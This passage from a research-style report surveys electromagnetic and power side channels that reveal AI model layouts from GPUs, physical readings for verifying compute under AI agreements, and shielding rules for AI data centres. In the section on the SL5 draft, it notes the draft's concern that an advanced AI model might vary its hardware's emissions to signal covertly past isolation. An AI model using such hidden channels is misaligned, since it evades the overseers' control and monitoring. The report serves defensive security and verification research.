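NVIDIA told the researchers that it was "continually investigating ways to minimize board emissions in future product designs" and would consider their findings. AMD replied that its engineers had reviewed the issue and that "no effective mitigations or fixes have been identified".

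Switching off DVFS to remove this leak exposed a different one on the NVIDIA cards. When a card was fixed at its highest performance level, a new signal appeared whose strength rose and fell with the amount of data moving in and out of memory. On one card, this signal raised website recognition accuracy from 63.9% to 89.1%, probably because memory traffic shows more detail than occasional frequency changes.

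### Reading a model's layout

The memory-traffic leak was more useful for studying AI. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that an NVIDIA card running a neural network moves to a high performance level and stays there, so an observer sees few changes of frequency, but the memory traffic still varies from layer to layer. Four of the five researchers had worked on the earlier study.

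Liang and colleagues recorded an NVIDIA RTX 2080 from 2 metres away, with and without a drywall partition, and could pick out the main layers of two well-known image networks by eye in the recordings. The time a layer took gave clues to its settings. With the same input, a layer of 64 five-by-five filters ran nearly four times as long as a layer of 64 three-by-three filters. Other combinations of settings took almost the same time as each other, and very short layers were hard to tell apart. Liang and colleagues call the work preliminary and state that it cannot recover weights. They used networks with public layouts and gave no overall success rate, so their results are better evidence that layout affects the signal than that an outsider could reconstruct an unfamiliar model.

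In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested unfamiliar models directly with a system called ModelSpy. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* credits the South Korean university KAIST with leading the work. The two first authors are at Zhejiang University in China, and KAIST's Jun Han is one of two corresponding authors.

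The team built 2,820 networks with between 2 and 152 layers. Some were variants of well-known image and language models, and others were random combinations of layers. They used 2,560 of these to train ModelSpy, a neural network that turns a recording into a list of layers and settings, and the other 260 to test it. They repeated the experiment on five NVIDIA consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti.

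The antenna and receiver were commercial products that fit in a 20-litre backpack, and capturing a signal took 0.12 seconds on average. Most of the effort went into preparation. For each card, the team collected 23,000 records of memory activity from inside their own machine, plus 2,600 radio recordings for training.

With the antenna usually a metre away, ModelSpy identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the time steps in the recordings and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. The first figure makes the result look better than it is, because a long layer covers more time steps than a short one. The reconstructed layer sequences needed an average of 14 corrections per 100 layers to match the true ones, and 20 for a deep image network called ResNet-101.

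These mistakes had little effect on accuracy. Reconstructed versions of four image networks, trained on the same data as the originals, came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. A real thief might not have that data. But a layout also helps someone who wants to fool a model, because they can build a stand-in and test altered pictures on it. Pictures designed on ModelSpy's stand-ins fooled the target roughly 20 percentage points more often than those designed on a mixture of common networks.

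The researchers then varied the conditions for one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 test networks each time:

| Conditions | Time steps labelled correctly | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
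| Antenna 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |

At 7 metres, the share of time steps that ModelSpy labelled correctly fell to 42.3%. A signal in open space is only about 3 decibels weaker at 7 metres than at 5, so ModelSpy must already have been near its limit at 5 metres. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 metres, although a preliminary test with a dish antenna succeeded from more than 10 metres. The wall tests were apparently done at short range, since the result without a wall matches the result from the standard setup. They are therefore weak evidence that ModelSpy would work through concrete from 5 metres.

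The networks used to test ModelSpy were not in its training data, but their kinds of layer and settings were. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty with kinds of layer or settings missing from that data. It also works best when the attacker can train it on hardware and software like the target's. When trained on one card and tested on another, it labelled about 92% of time steps correctly within the RTX 30 series and 86% within the 40 series, but only 70.5% when the two cards came from different series. When it was trained on networks running in PyTorch, a popular AI software library, and tested on networks running in a rival library, TensorFlow, accuracy was 66.9%. Training on both libraries brought accuracy back to 95%. An outsider who wanted to study a company's custom chips and private software might have nothing suitable to train it on.

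### Why the weights stay hidden

ModelSpy does not attempt to recover weights, and the signal it uses is a poor source for them. A chip fetches a weight from memory in much the same way whatever its value, so the volume of memory traffic can reveal a layer's size but little about its weights. The values have more effect on the arithmetic, which the processor's own clock controls. Zhan and colleagues could hardly detect that clock from a distance, and Horvath and colleagues also found its emissions much weaker than the memory's. Horvath's team partially ranked three weights from 100 centimetres away, which is the most any of these studies has learned about weights outside the near field.

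The distant measurements therefore expose an AI model's layout first, whereas a cipher's design is often public and its key is the secret worth protecting. ModelSpy poses little risk to an operator that publishes its layouts, but an operator that treats them as trade secrets has more reason to worry about who can stand in a nearby corridor.

### Proposed defences

Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming the leak with radio noise, or running dummy models on the same GPU to disguise the real one. But the leak covers frequencies that Wi-Fi also uses, so jamming it could disrupt the office network. Dummy models take up computing time, which is scarce on a busy accelerator.

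Good shielding avoids both problems. Zhan and colleagues found that shielding fabric taped to the sides of a computer case hid the signal from simple inspection but not from their fuller analysis, and concluded that cases need more careful engineering. They also suggested making DVFS less responsive to small changes in workload, which would blur the signal but waste energy. This would do little to protect AI models, whose layouts leak through memory traffic while the performance level stays the same.

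### From one card to a hall of thousands

All the cards in these experiments were consumer products, although Popular Science's headline mentions AI servers. Hardware in a data centre should be harder to measure from a distance. Data-centre accelerators generally have their memory stacked beside the processor in the same package, and the much shorter connections probably radiate less. The machines also sit in metal cabinets, and the public is usually further away. At 100 metres, a card's signal in open space would be about 24 decibels weaker than at 6 metres, a factor of nearly 280. ModelSpy's normal range is shorter than the 8 metres at which Germany's zoning table begins.

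Machines in a cloud data centre might also mask one another's signals, as *Background on TEMPEST*, the CRS memorandum, suggests (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026). If 10,000 accelerators did unrelated work and their signals reached the antenna equally strongly, each signal would be 40 decibels below the rest combined.

That calculation assumes that the signals overlap completely, but they may not. Zhan and colleagues put two computers with the same model of graphics card less than a metre apart and placed their antenna 3 metres from both. One computer showed a blinking cursor and the other played a video. The researchers could aim the antenna to pick up only the computer they wanted. Even when it received both, they could separate the signals, because small imperfections made the two clocks run at slightly different frequencies. A second machine is therefore not enough to hide the first, but with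 thousands of machines the clock frequencies would be much closer together, and separating the signals could become impossible.

Training poses a more basic problem for the masking argument, because the chips do related work. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and all the chips go through the same layers at the same time, so their memory traffic would rise and fall together. The combined signal would have the same pattern as one chip's signal but be stronger. In the ideal case, 10,000 chips would produce 40 decibels more power than one, more than offsetting the 24 decibels lost between 6 and 100 metres.

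The combined emissions of many chips running together would still mask whatever differs from chip to chip, such as the data each one is processing. An observer would need to know that data to work out the weights, so masking may protect the weights even where it fails to protect the layout.

A real training run would fall short of the ideal case, perhaps by a long way. ResNet-101 finishes in about a tenth of a second on a fast GPU, so delays of even a millisecond between chips would blur the signals from successive layers together. Developers also divide large models among many chips, so different chips may be working on different layers at the same moment. The large power swings that Jensen and colleagues estimate for training jobs imply that the chips stay in step through whole phases of computing and communicating, but not that they do so for each layer. An outsider might therefore detect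 the slow rhythm of a training run, which would also appear in the site's power draw, without being able to work out the model's layout.

Masking should work better for inference, because servers handle different requests at different times. But a company may run the same model on most of its machines, so an observer who could isolate one would learn the layout of them all.

None of these studies tests whether the pattern of layers becomes clearer when many chips train one model together. Xiao and colleagues leave systems with several GPUs to future work, although they suggest that multiple antennas might separate the signals. Only Zhan and colleagues tested more than one machine, and the two desktop computers in their office were not working in step. A direct test would record a single accelerator and then a full rack, first with every chip doing a different job and then with all of them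 training one model. If the pattern were clearer when the chips trained together, operators would have to rely on distance and shielding alone to protect the layout of a model in training.

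## Whether power and other physical readings can show what a cluster is running

An eavesdropper can use only the signals that escape from a building. Under an agreement on AI, a verifier could have much better access, because the prover would let it attach sensors to the chips or their power cables. The verifier would also need to learn less, because checking whether the prover has honestly declared all of its work does not require knowing the model weights.

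### How compute accounting would work

The analog-sensor layer that Baker and colleagues proposed in their RAND paper relies on *compute accounting*. The verifier estimates how much computing a cluster has done and checks that the declared work adds up to nearly all of it:

1. The prover declares, in confidence, which models, data and code it ran on the cluster.
2. The verifier re-runs random segments of that work on machines it trusts, and checks that the results roughly match the declared ones.
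3. The verifier calculates how much computing all the declared work should have taken.
4. The verifier uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing the cluster really did. A large surplus suggests undeclared work.

Re-running samples tests whether the declared work is genuine but cannot reveal work the prover did not declare, so the verifier also needs the sensors.

The last step is the hardest, because no outside sensor counts operations directly. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical top speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They describe three ways of dealing with this variation.

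The simplest is to count the hours for which the chips were active and ask how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on chips that can do 10<sup>15</sup> a second, roughly the top speed of NVIDIA's H100. At 50% utilisation, which is common in training, the run takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. If the verifier assumed 60%, it would expect the run to take only 4.6 million chip-hours, and an honest developer would seem to be hiding a sixth of its computing. If the verifier assumed 40%, it would expect 6.9 million, and a developer could hide 1.4 million chip-hours of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high figure, and perhaps help honest developers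 who fall short of it to run their chips more efficiently.

A verifier can also estimate how much computation the chips did by measuring the energy they used and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This ratio varies with the type of arithmetic, the memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that on the A100 it also varies with the data. Real workloads probably differ less than the matrices in their test, but a verifier who ignored the effect could mistake a change in the data for extra work.

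An energy estimate also includes operations that an honest declaration might omit, such as the calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An agreement could cap this repetition, but a strict cap would make training less efficient.

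In the most detailed approach, the verifier compares power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, and counts the hours in which the two match. It can get the expected pattern by running the same work on similar chips or by calculating it from a model of the hardware.

All three approaches need a way to predict how a given workload will behave on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list this workload modelling among the main unsolved problems. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that earlier methods of converting operations into energy relied largely on theoretical efficiency figures, so their accuracy in practice is uncertain. The paper checks one such method against measured power, but only for language-model training in which arithmetic is the bottleneck, whereas inference is often limited by memory.

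The owner of a cluster can estimate its utilisation more easily. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) derives it from the clock speed and a single counter on each chip, which records how busy the Tensor Cores are. A verifier could use the same counter only if it trusted the prover's chips and software.

### Sensors that both sides can trust

A few standard electricity meters might be enough to measure a whole data centre's power use, but the reading would include cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Estimating and subtracting their share would add error. Measuring each accelerator would be more precise but might require altering servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might need one device per chip to keep margins of error small, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices. One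 per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

The verifier must also be sure that nobody has tampered with the sensors and that all the power reaching the chips passes through them. Tamper-evident seals, cameras and inspections of random samples would help. Packaging that prevents tampering is much harder to make, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as another unsolved problem.

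The prover worries instead that a sensor might record or transmit more than the parties agreed. In one precedent, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors read monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision. The owner of a data centre could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden functions.

### Counting operations on a small board

Some laws define the most advanced AI models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>, but regulators rely on figures from the developers. In a pilot experiment, a researcher tested whether power readings could provide an independent estimate. The experiment ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, the same kind of small NVIDIA board that Horvath and colleagues used.

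The researcher trained small language models on random data with 26 different settings, and kept the 21 runs in which the GPU was busy at least 80% of the time. The estimator combined the power drawn by the board's processors with the activity of its memory, both measured by the board's own sensors. It needed calibration on runs whose operation counts were already known, so the researcher calibrated it on 14 of the runs, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with 200 different splits of the runs.

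The estimates were off by 4.5% on average, with almost no overall bias high or low. But in 59% of the divisions, the estimator was off by more than 10% on at least one of the seven test runs.

This is encouraging for such a simple method, but the conditions were easy. Every run used the same number format, although a 16-bit operation generally takes less energy than a 32-bit one. The board draws at most 25 watts and has a single GPU, so the experiment involved no communication between chips, which takes up part of a large training run. A verifier would also have to repeat the calibration for every type of chip.

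Even a small percentage error matters on a large run. A 4.5% error on a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost half the EU's threshold for a separate model. This is why Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods suit situations where a small share of undeclared computing would do little harm. They expect that harm to grow over the course of an agreement, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computing.

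### Recognising the kind of work

In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues tried to identify transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from the power and temperature readings that an NVIDIA GPU makes available to ordinary programs. Their most relevant tests ran inference with known models on an A40, a data-centre GPU. A classifier identified each model's family and, for models in the classifier's training data, the number of layers and of attention heads, which are parallel parts of each layer. Family identification stayed above 89% on average when other programs were also using the GPU.

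The researchers presented this as an attack on other customers of a shared GPU, but a verifier could use the same kind of evidence to check a declared architecture. The result also means a prover cannot assume a slow, simple power reading is harmless. A prover that considers its model's architecture secret would want the verifier's equipment to reduce the readings to a yes or no before anyone saw them.

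Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, studied how to tell whether a GPU is training a model, the question that matters most for many proposed rules. They took nine of the GPU's built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The extra computing that training requires makes it harder to pass off as inference. For each token, training does the same forward calculation as inference, then a backward one, about twice as large, to work out how to adjust the weights, so it takes roughly three times as much computing.

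Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe, a sensor that a verifier could own, around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPU. They recorded it running 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads. Training stood out mainly because of the weight update in each cycle, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip probably waits for its memory during the update, so its power draw briefly dips.

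| | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The GPU itself | The GPU itself | Probe on the power cables |
| Main hardware | One A40 | Nine NVIDIA models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Data | 100 two-minute recordings per model | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 five-second recordings |
| Task | Identify the model family | Tell training from everything else | Tell training, inference and non-AI work apart |
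| Accuracy | 95% for language models, 91% for vision models | 98.2% | 97% |

The two studies of training suggest that the difference is real and does not depend on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right more than 99% of the time when they trained it on eight of their nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, whichever one they left out. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models that were not in its training data.

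These accuracy figures are less reassuring for a verifier than they look. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows without training. At that rate, a GPU running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier could wait for many alarms in a row before acting, but this would help only if the errors were scattered. If there were one kind of legitimate work that the classifier mistook for training, the alarms would keep coming. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their training runs so that every recording contained at least one full weight update. Their result therefore does not cover recordings that fall between updates.

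The largest setup in these studies had eight GPUs, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with clusters of thousands. Training may be easier to recognise at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari found it easier to recognise on several GPUs than on one, because the chips exchange data in a distinctive way. But the sensors may be harder to install. Gargiulo and Kulp's GPU was a separate card with its own power cables, which were easy to clamp a probe around.

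A determined prover could shape its workloads to give misleading readings, and in both studies some deliberately disguised training escaped detection.

Another weakness of built-in readings is that they pass through software the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari's result holds only if some protected part of the chip guarantees that the readings are genuine. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that will use separate sensors for this reason. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier that trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it can learn by measuring how quickly a GPU responds to tests of its processing and memory. Delays can indicate that the GPU is busy with other work, but they are less informative about what that work is.

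### The electricity connection

A meter at a site's grid connection can measure its energy use without access to the servers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include energy monitoring among the methods a state could use without the other side's consent. They think a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use would reasonably approximate its total operations, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

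A power reading is most useful for setting an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100-class chips, so a site that never drew more than one megawatt could run only about 1,000. The training run in the earlier example would take that site about 230 days instead of 23. The only assumption needed about the software is a generous figure for utilisation.

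Meters are also well suited to checking that chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat a shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt about what a facility is doing. Verifying a shutdown avoids nearly all the difficulties of workload modelling, because a hall full of working accelerators uses far more power than an idle one. An agreement to halt all training would be easier to check with meters if it also required the chips to stand idle, but that would also stop legitimate inference.

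It is less clear whether a large training run is visible in a site's power demand while other work continues. The evidence so far is suggestive. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data, and the power swings that Jensen and colleagues describe are estimates. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure data centres by Patel and colleagues, who found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. That study comes closest to real conditions, but it was done to plan power capacity for machines whose work the operator already knew, and it did not test whether an outsider could pick out an unknown training run from the site's total demand.

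At a facility drawing a gigawatt, the 28-megawatt swing that Jensen and colleagues estimated for a job on 50,000 GPUs would be less than 3% of the total. A regular rhythm can still stand out, because averaging many cycles reduces irregular noise. But operators may smooth out such swings to reduce strain on the grid, and the batteries or other equipment they use would also weaken the signal at the meter.

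### Observation from outside

Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, which sensors inside declared ones cannot do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Analysts look mainly for the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. By the earlier arithmetic, a 10-megawatt site could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three weeks and one of 10<sup>26</sup> in under eight months. Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to look for the largest hidden projects, but they could miss a site able to train a model that the EU's rules would cover.

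Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat, which is hard to conceal. Heat can show that a building is in use and roughly how much power it consumes. It cannot show whether the equipment is running training or inference, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat either way. The building and its cooling system would also blur a cycle that lasts about a second.

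Documents fill in some of what images miss. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company records and satellite images to identify facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It deliberately looked only for large sites, so a government might find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though it did not necessarily know where the chips were.

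Outsiders can observe some data centres' power generation even from space. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used a NASA satellite to measure air pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis. The site had roughly 770,000 GPUs in July 2026 and needed nearly a gigawatt for computing. The researchers first detected a plume in December 2025, shortly after the turbines started, and estimated it at 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to about 1,250 kilograms an hour. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggested that the operator was not yet running all of them.

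The satellite gave independent evidence that the power plant was working and growing, but not of what the GPUs were doing. Each estimate was an average over two weeks, which is far too long to show the cycle of a training run. The method also depended on the turbines being unusually dirty. Most had no equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, and after February, emissions averaged 19 times the level expected under the site's permit for permanent turbines. Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected the permitted level. A data centre that drew its power from the grid would produce no such plume on site.

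Baker and colleagues count satellite and infrared images as supplements to their six layers, mainly for choosing sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about the long run. They argue that as dangerous capabilities require fewer chips, searches for hidden facilities will fail before monitoring of known ones does, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

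### Whether totals are enough

Researchers disagree about how much an agreement should rely on readings like these. Baker and colleagues see analog sensors as one useful layer among several, partly because they can be added to existing data centres and do not depend on security features inside the prover's chips. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues for recording individual workloads instead. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

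Cankaya starts from the rules that rival states might want to verify. They might agree to deploy only approved models, to ban certain applications such as covert influence campaigns, or to require that advanced models reason in text that people can read. Measuring total training operations, or the split between training and inference, would reveal little about compliance with any of these rules. The hardest case is an approved model doing forbidden work, because drafting propaganda may use the same chips, for the same time and at much the same power, as drafting advertisements.

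The draft therefore calls for network taps to collect evidence that uniquely identifies every pass of data through a model. The prover would keep the underlying data, and the verifier would receive only short digital fingerprints of it. The verifier would later ask to check a random selection of the data inside a secured facility. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsified just 0.1% of its records, however many records there are.

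A power meter cannot match this precision, and Baker and colleagues largely accept this, describing broad workload classification as too coarse to complete any of the tasks in their framework. Their sensor layer gets its detailed evidence from re-running samples of declared work, which identifies the models, data and code involved. The sensors then check for undeclared work. Cankaya's objection therefore applies more strongly to a scheme that uses power readings alone than to RAND's proposal.

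The disagreement also depends on what an agreement is for. If it limits how much computing goes into training, or pauses training, totals are close to what the verifier needs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two kinds of work converge, and that inference is becoming another way to make models more capable. A limit on training would then miss part of what it was meant to control, even if the sensors worked perfectly.

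Physical readings are still useful when there are detailed records, because even a perfect check of the records works only if they are complete. Cankaya keeps a supporting role for resource accounting, which would compare what the hardware could have produced with what it did produce, using the taps and tests of the chips' memory. The analog sensors in the draft are instead for detecting suspicious radio or sound signals from servers that are supposed to be isolated.

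Power meters could still help such a system because they fail for different reasons than the taps do. Someone who got data past the taps would still have to explain the electricity the hidden work used. A discrepancy of a few percent would prove little, given the errors in workload modelling, but a cluster that used twice the power expected from its records would give inspectors a clear reason to look inside.

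## Emanation rules drafted for AI data centres

A verifier may want to read a cluster's physical signals, but the cluster's owner has good reason to suppress them. Since 2024, security specialists have been drafting rules to protect AI data centres from spies. Some drafts borrow directly from TEMPEST and the US government's rules for secure rooms, while others do not cover emanations.

### RAND's five security levels

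Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

TEMPEST appears at SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable states. These states can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. At this level, the system that stores a model's weights should resist eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise above all others. It adds a completely isolated network, measures such as injected noise and time delays to hinder side-channel attacks, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. That last requirement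 suggests that ICD 705, the directive on secure rooms, would apply, and with it TEMPEST.

RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, not of the architecture, which it describes as harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it. But Xiao and colleagues recovered the architecture from several metres away, and nobody has published a recovery of weights from that distance. Present evidence therefore gives more reason to shield against distant antennas to protect the architecture than to protect the weights.

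RAND has since extended its security levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes facilities with emanation shielding among the measures for the top two levels, along with government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. The experts consulted for the report thought that even weak attackers could easily obtain secrets through people. Shielding the servers does not stop an employee from describing a model's design at a conference, so it makes sense to deal with easier routes first.

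At least one leading company's stated commitments are far below these levels. According to the article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company has raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. It is a draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a project that the Institute for Security and Technology describes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but do not imply that they endorse the whole draft.

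The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A company could not put up a shielded building in that time, so the first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

The assumed adversary is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion on the task. The rules are meant mainly for a company close to fully automating its own AI research, since other states would have strong reasons to steal its models. Published experiments are limited evidence of what such an adversary could do. Xiao and colleagues used commercial equipment that fits in a backpack, so their range of about 6 metres is better read as the minimum a state could achieve than as a safe distance.

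The draft describes two layers of shielding. The outer layer surrounds a *Red Zone*, a hardened area that contains every machine with network access to protected information. The company would build the zone to part of ICD 705, with TEMPEST countermeasures "per NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92", the NSA's 1992 test standard. The countermeasures include shielding against radio signals and dedicated power conditioning to stop anyone learning about the work inside by analysing the power line. The draft also bans wireless devices.

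The inner layer protects *Weight Enclaves*, isolated groups of machines with direct access to the most sensitive models. Their racks must meet the NSA 94-106 specification for shielded enclosures, or an equivalent. The paper gives the NSA requirement as 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for shielding the racks as well as the building: states can extract secrets from emissions, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly. Boak's cipher machines leaked by accident, whereas the draft treats the software as a possible insider. A shielded building would not stop a model in one rack from signalling to a receiver in another, but a shielded rack could. The draft presents this kind of signalling only as a possibility and cites no demonstration of it.

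They list several questions that remain open:

- which TEMPEST zone classification a Red Zone should have
- whether the racks need the full 100 decibels or could meet a reduced specification
- whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that Red Zones share
- whether a company's own certification of its facility provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation

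Kuhn's figures for office equipment help with the second question. By those figures, 100 decibels are needed only if the antenna is about 30 centimetres away, and about 60 if it is 30 metres away. In a guarded Red Zone, an antenna about 30 centimetres from a rack would have to belong to an insider or be a hidden device. The full specification therefore makes most sense for a company that does not trust the people and equipment in its own server room, which is consistent with the draft's concern about insiders and covert signals. A company worried only about people outside the fence could also rely on distance and the building's shielding.

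For the leaks that researchers have measured, 100 decibels of protection leaves a wide margin. In open space, it weakens a signal as much as moving 100,000 times further away, so a graphics card that someone could read from 6 metres would appear to be 600 kilometres away. A large cluster would reduce that margin. If 10,000 chips ran the same layers at the same time but their radio waves did not line up, the combined signal would be 40 decibels stronger than one chip's, leaving 60 decibels of protection. If the waves lined up exactly, the signal would be 80 decibels stronger, leaving only 20. Exact alignment is unlikely because the clocks of separate machines run at slightly different frequencies.

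### What civilian standards leave out

NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies the new threats. NIST published the draft in July 2026 as Special Publication 800-239 and invited comments until 25 September.

The draft contains nothing about compromising emanations, TEMPEST or shielding. It mentions side channels three times in passing, as a threat to virtual machines that share hardware, as a risk between customers of the same data centre, and as a way to steal credentials from the small processors that let administrators manage servers remotely. None of the proposed solutions deals specifically with side channels.

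The closest safeguard to an emanation rule is confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data from the operator and other software while a chip processes it. This does not necessarily protect against someone who measures the chip. As Thiergart and colleagues point out, the data must exist unencrypted during the calculation, and commercial designs do not claim to resist physical attacks.

Scope explains part of the omission. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the building, its power and its cooling to a separate effort, where rules on shielding would more naturally belong. But side channels between customers are within the draft's scope, and it covers them thinly, even though earlier research had already used a GPU's own power and temperature readings to identify another user's language model.

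Other security standards often have the same gap as NIST's new draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews how well widely used standards, including several from NIST, suit data centres that train leading models. It finds that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. But none of its own near-term recommendations concerns emanations. It puts more weight on protecting saved copies of models and the networks that administrators use to control the hardware.

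NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, helps explain the gap. Its entry on emissions refers organisations to national policy, applied according to how sensitive or classified their information is. A company with unclassified model weights may therefore have no specific rule to follow. The SL5 draft fills in this entry by naming the 1992 standard.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that NIST develop a dedicated standard in phases. The first phase would set out current best practice, and later phases would aim to stop sophisticated states. The July draft could become part of the first phase, since it offers basic recommendations and NIST intends to build more detailed guidelines on it.

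### Borrowing a test without its limits

The SL5 draft borrows from the NSA twice, and one borrowing is far more useful to a private company than the other. TEMPEST/1-92 is a laboratory test for complete pieces of equipment, but the draft cites it as a guide to building a shielded room. The draft's reference list links to a transcription of the censored copy, which lacks the emission limits, so a company using it could not tell whether its equipment had passed.

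Getting the missing pages would require government help. When the NSA released the censored copy, it wrote that most of the 22 TEMPEST documents covered by the same request were still classified SECRET. Thiergart and colleagues discuss government help with vetting staff, encrypting network links and sourcing trustworthy chips, but they do not explain how a company would obtain the emission limits.

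The standard is also decades older than the first rack of AI accelerators, and the NSA removed the data rates to which it applies. Thiergart and colleagues cite no test of an AI rack against it, so they offer no evidence that such a rack could pass, or that passing would hide a model's layout. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware probably has poor defences against side channels, and adds that independent researchers struggle to study the hardware because its designs are secret.

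Frequent repairs would also make the test hard to apply. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under Germany's approval rules, a computer repaired with an unapproved part counts as a new product and needs a new approval. An AI company that adopted similar rules would need to get every likely replacement part approved in advance.

The enclosure specification is much easier to adopt, because its main figure is public and a company can test an empty rack. Replacing a chip does not change the test result, as long as technicians close the door properly. But they must open the shield for each repair, and Thiergart and colleagues do not report how well such a rack performs with the power, cooling and network connections of a working AI system. The Signal Corps rejected Bell's enclosed mixer partly because it trapped heat and was difficult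 to maintain, and AI accelerators produce far more heat than a wartime teletypewriter mixer.

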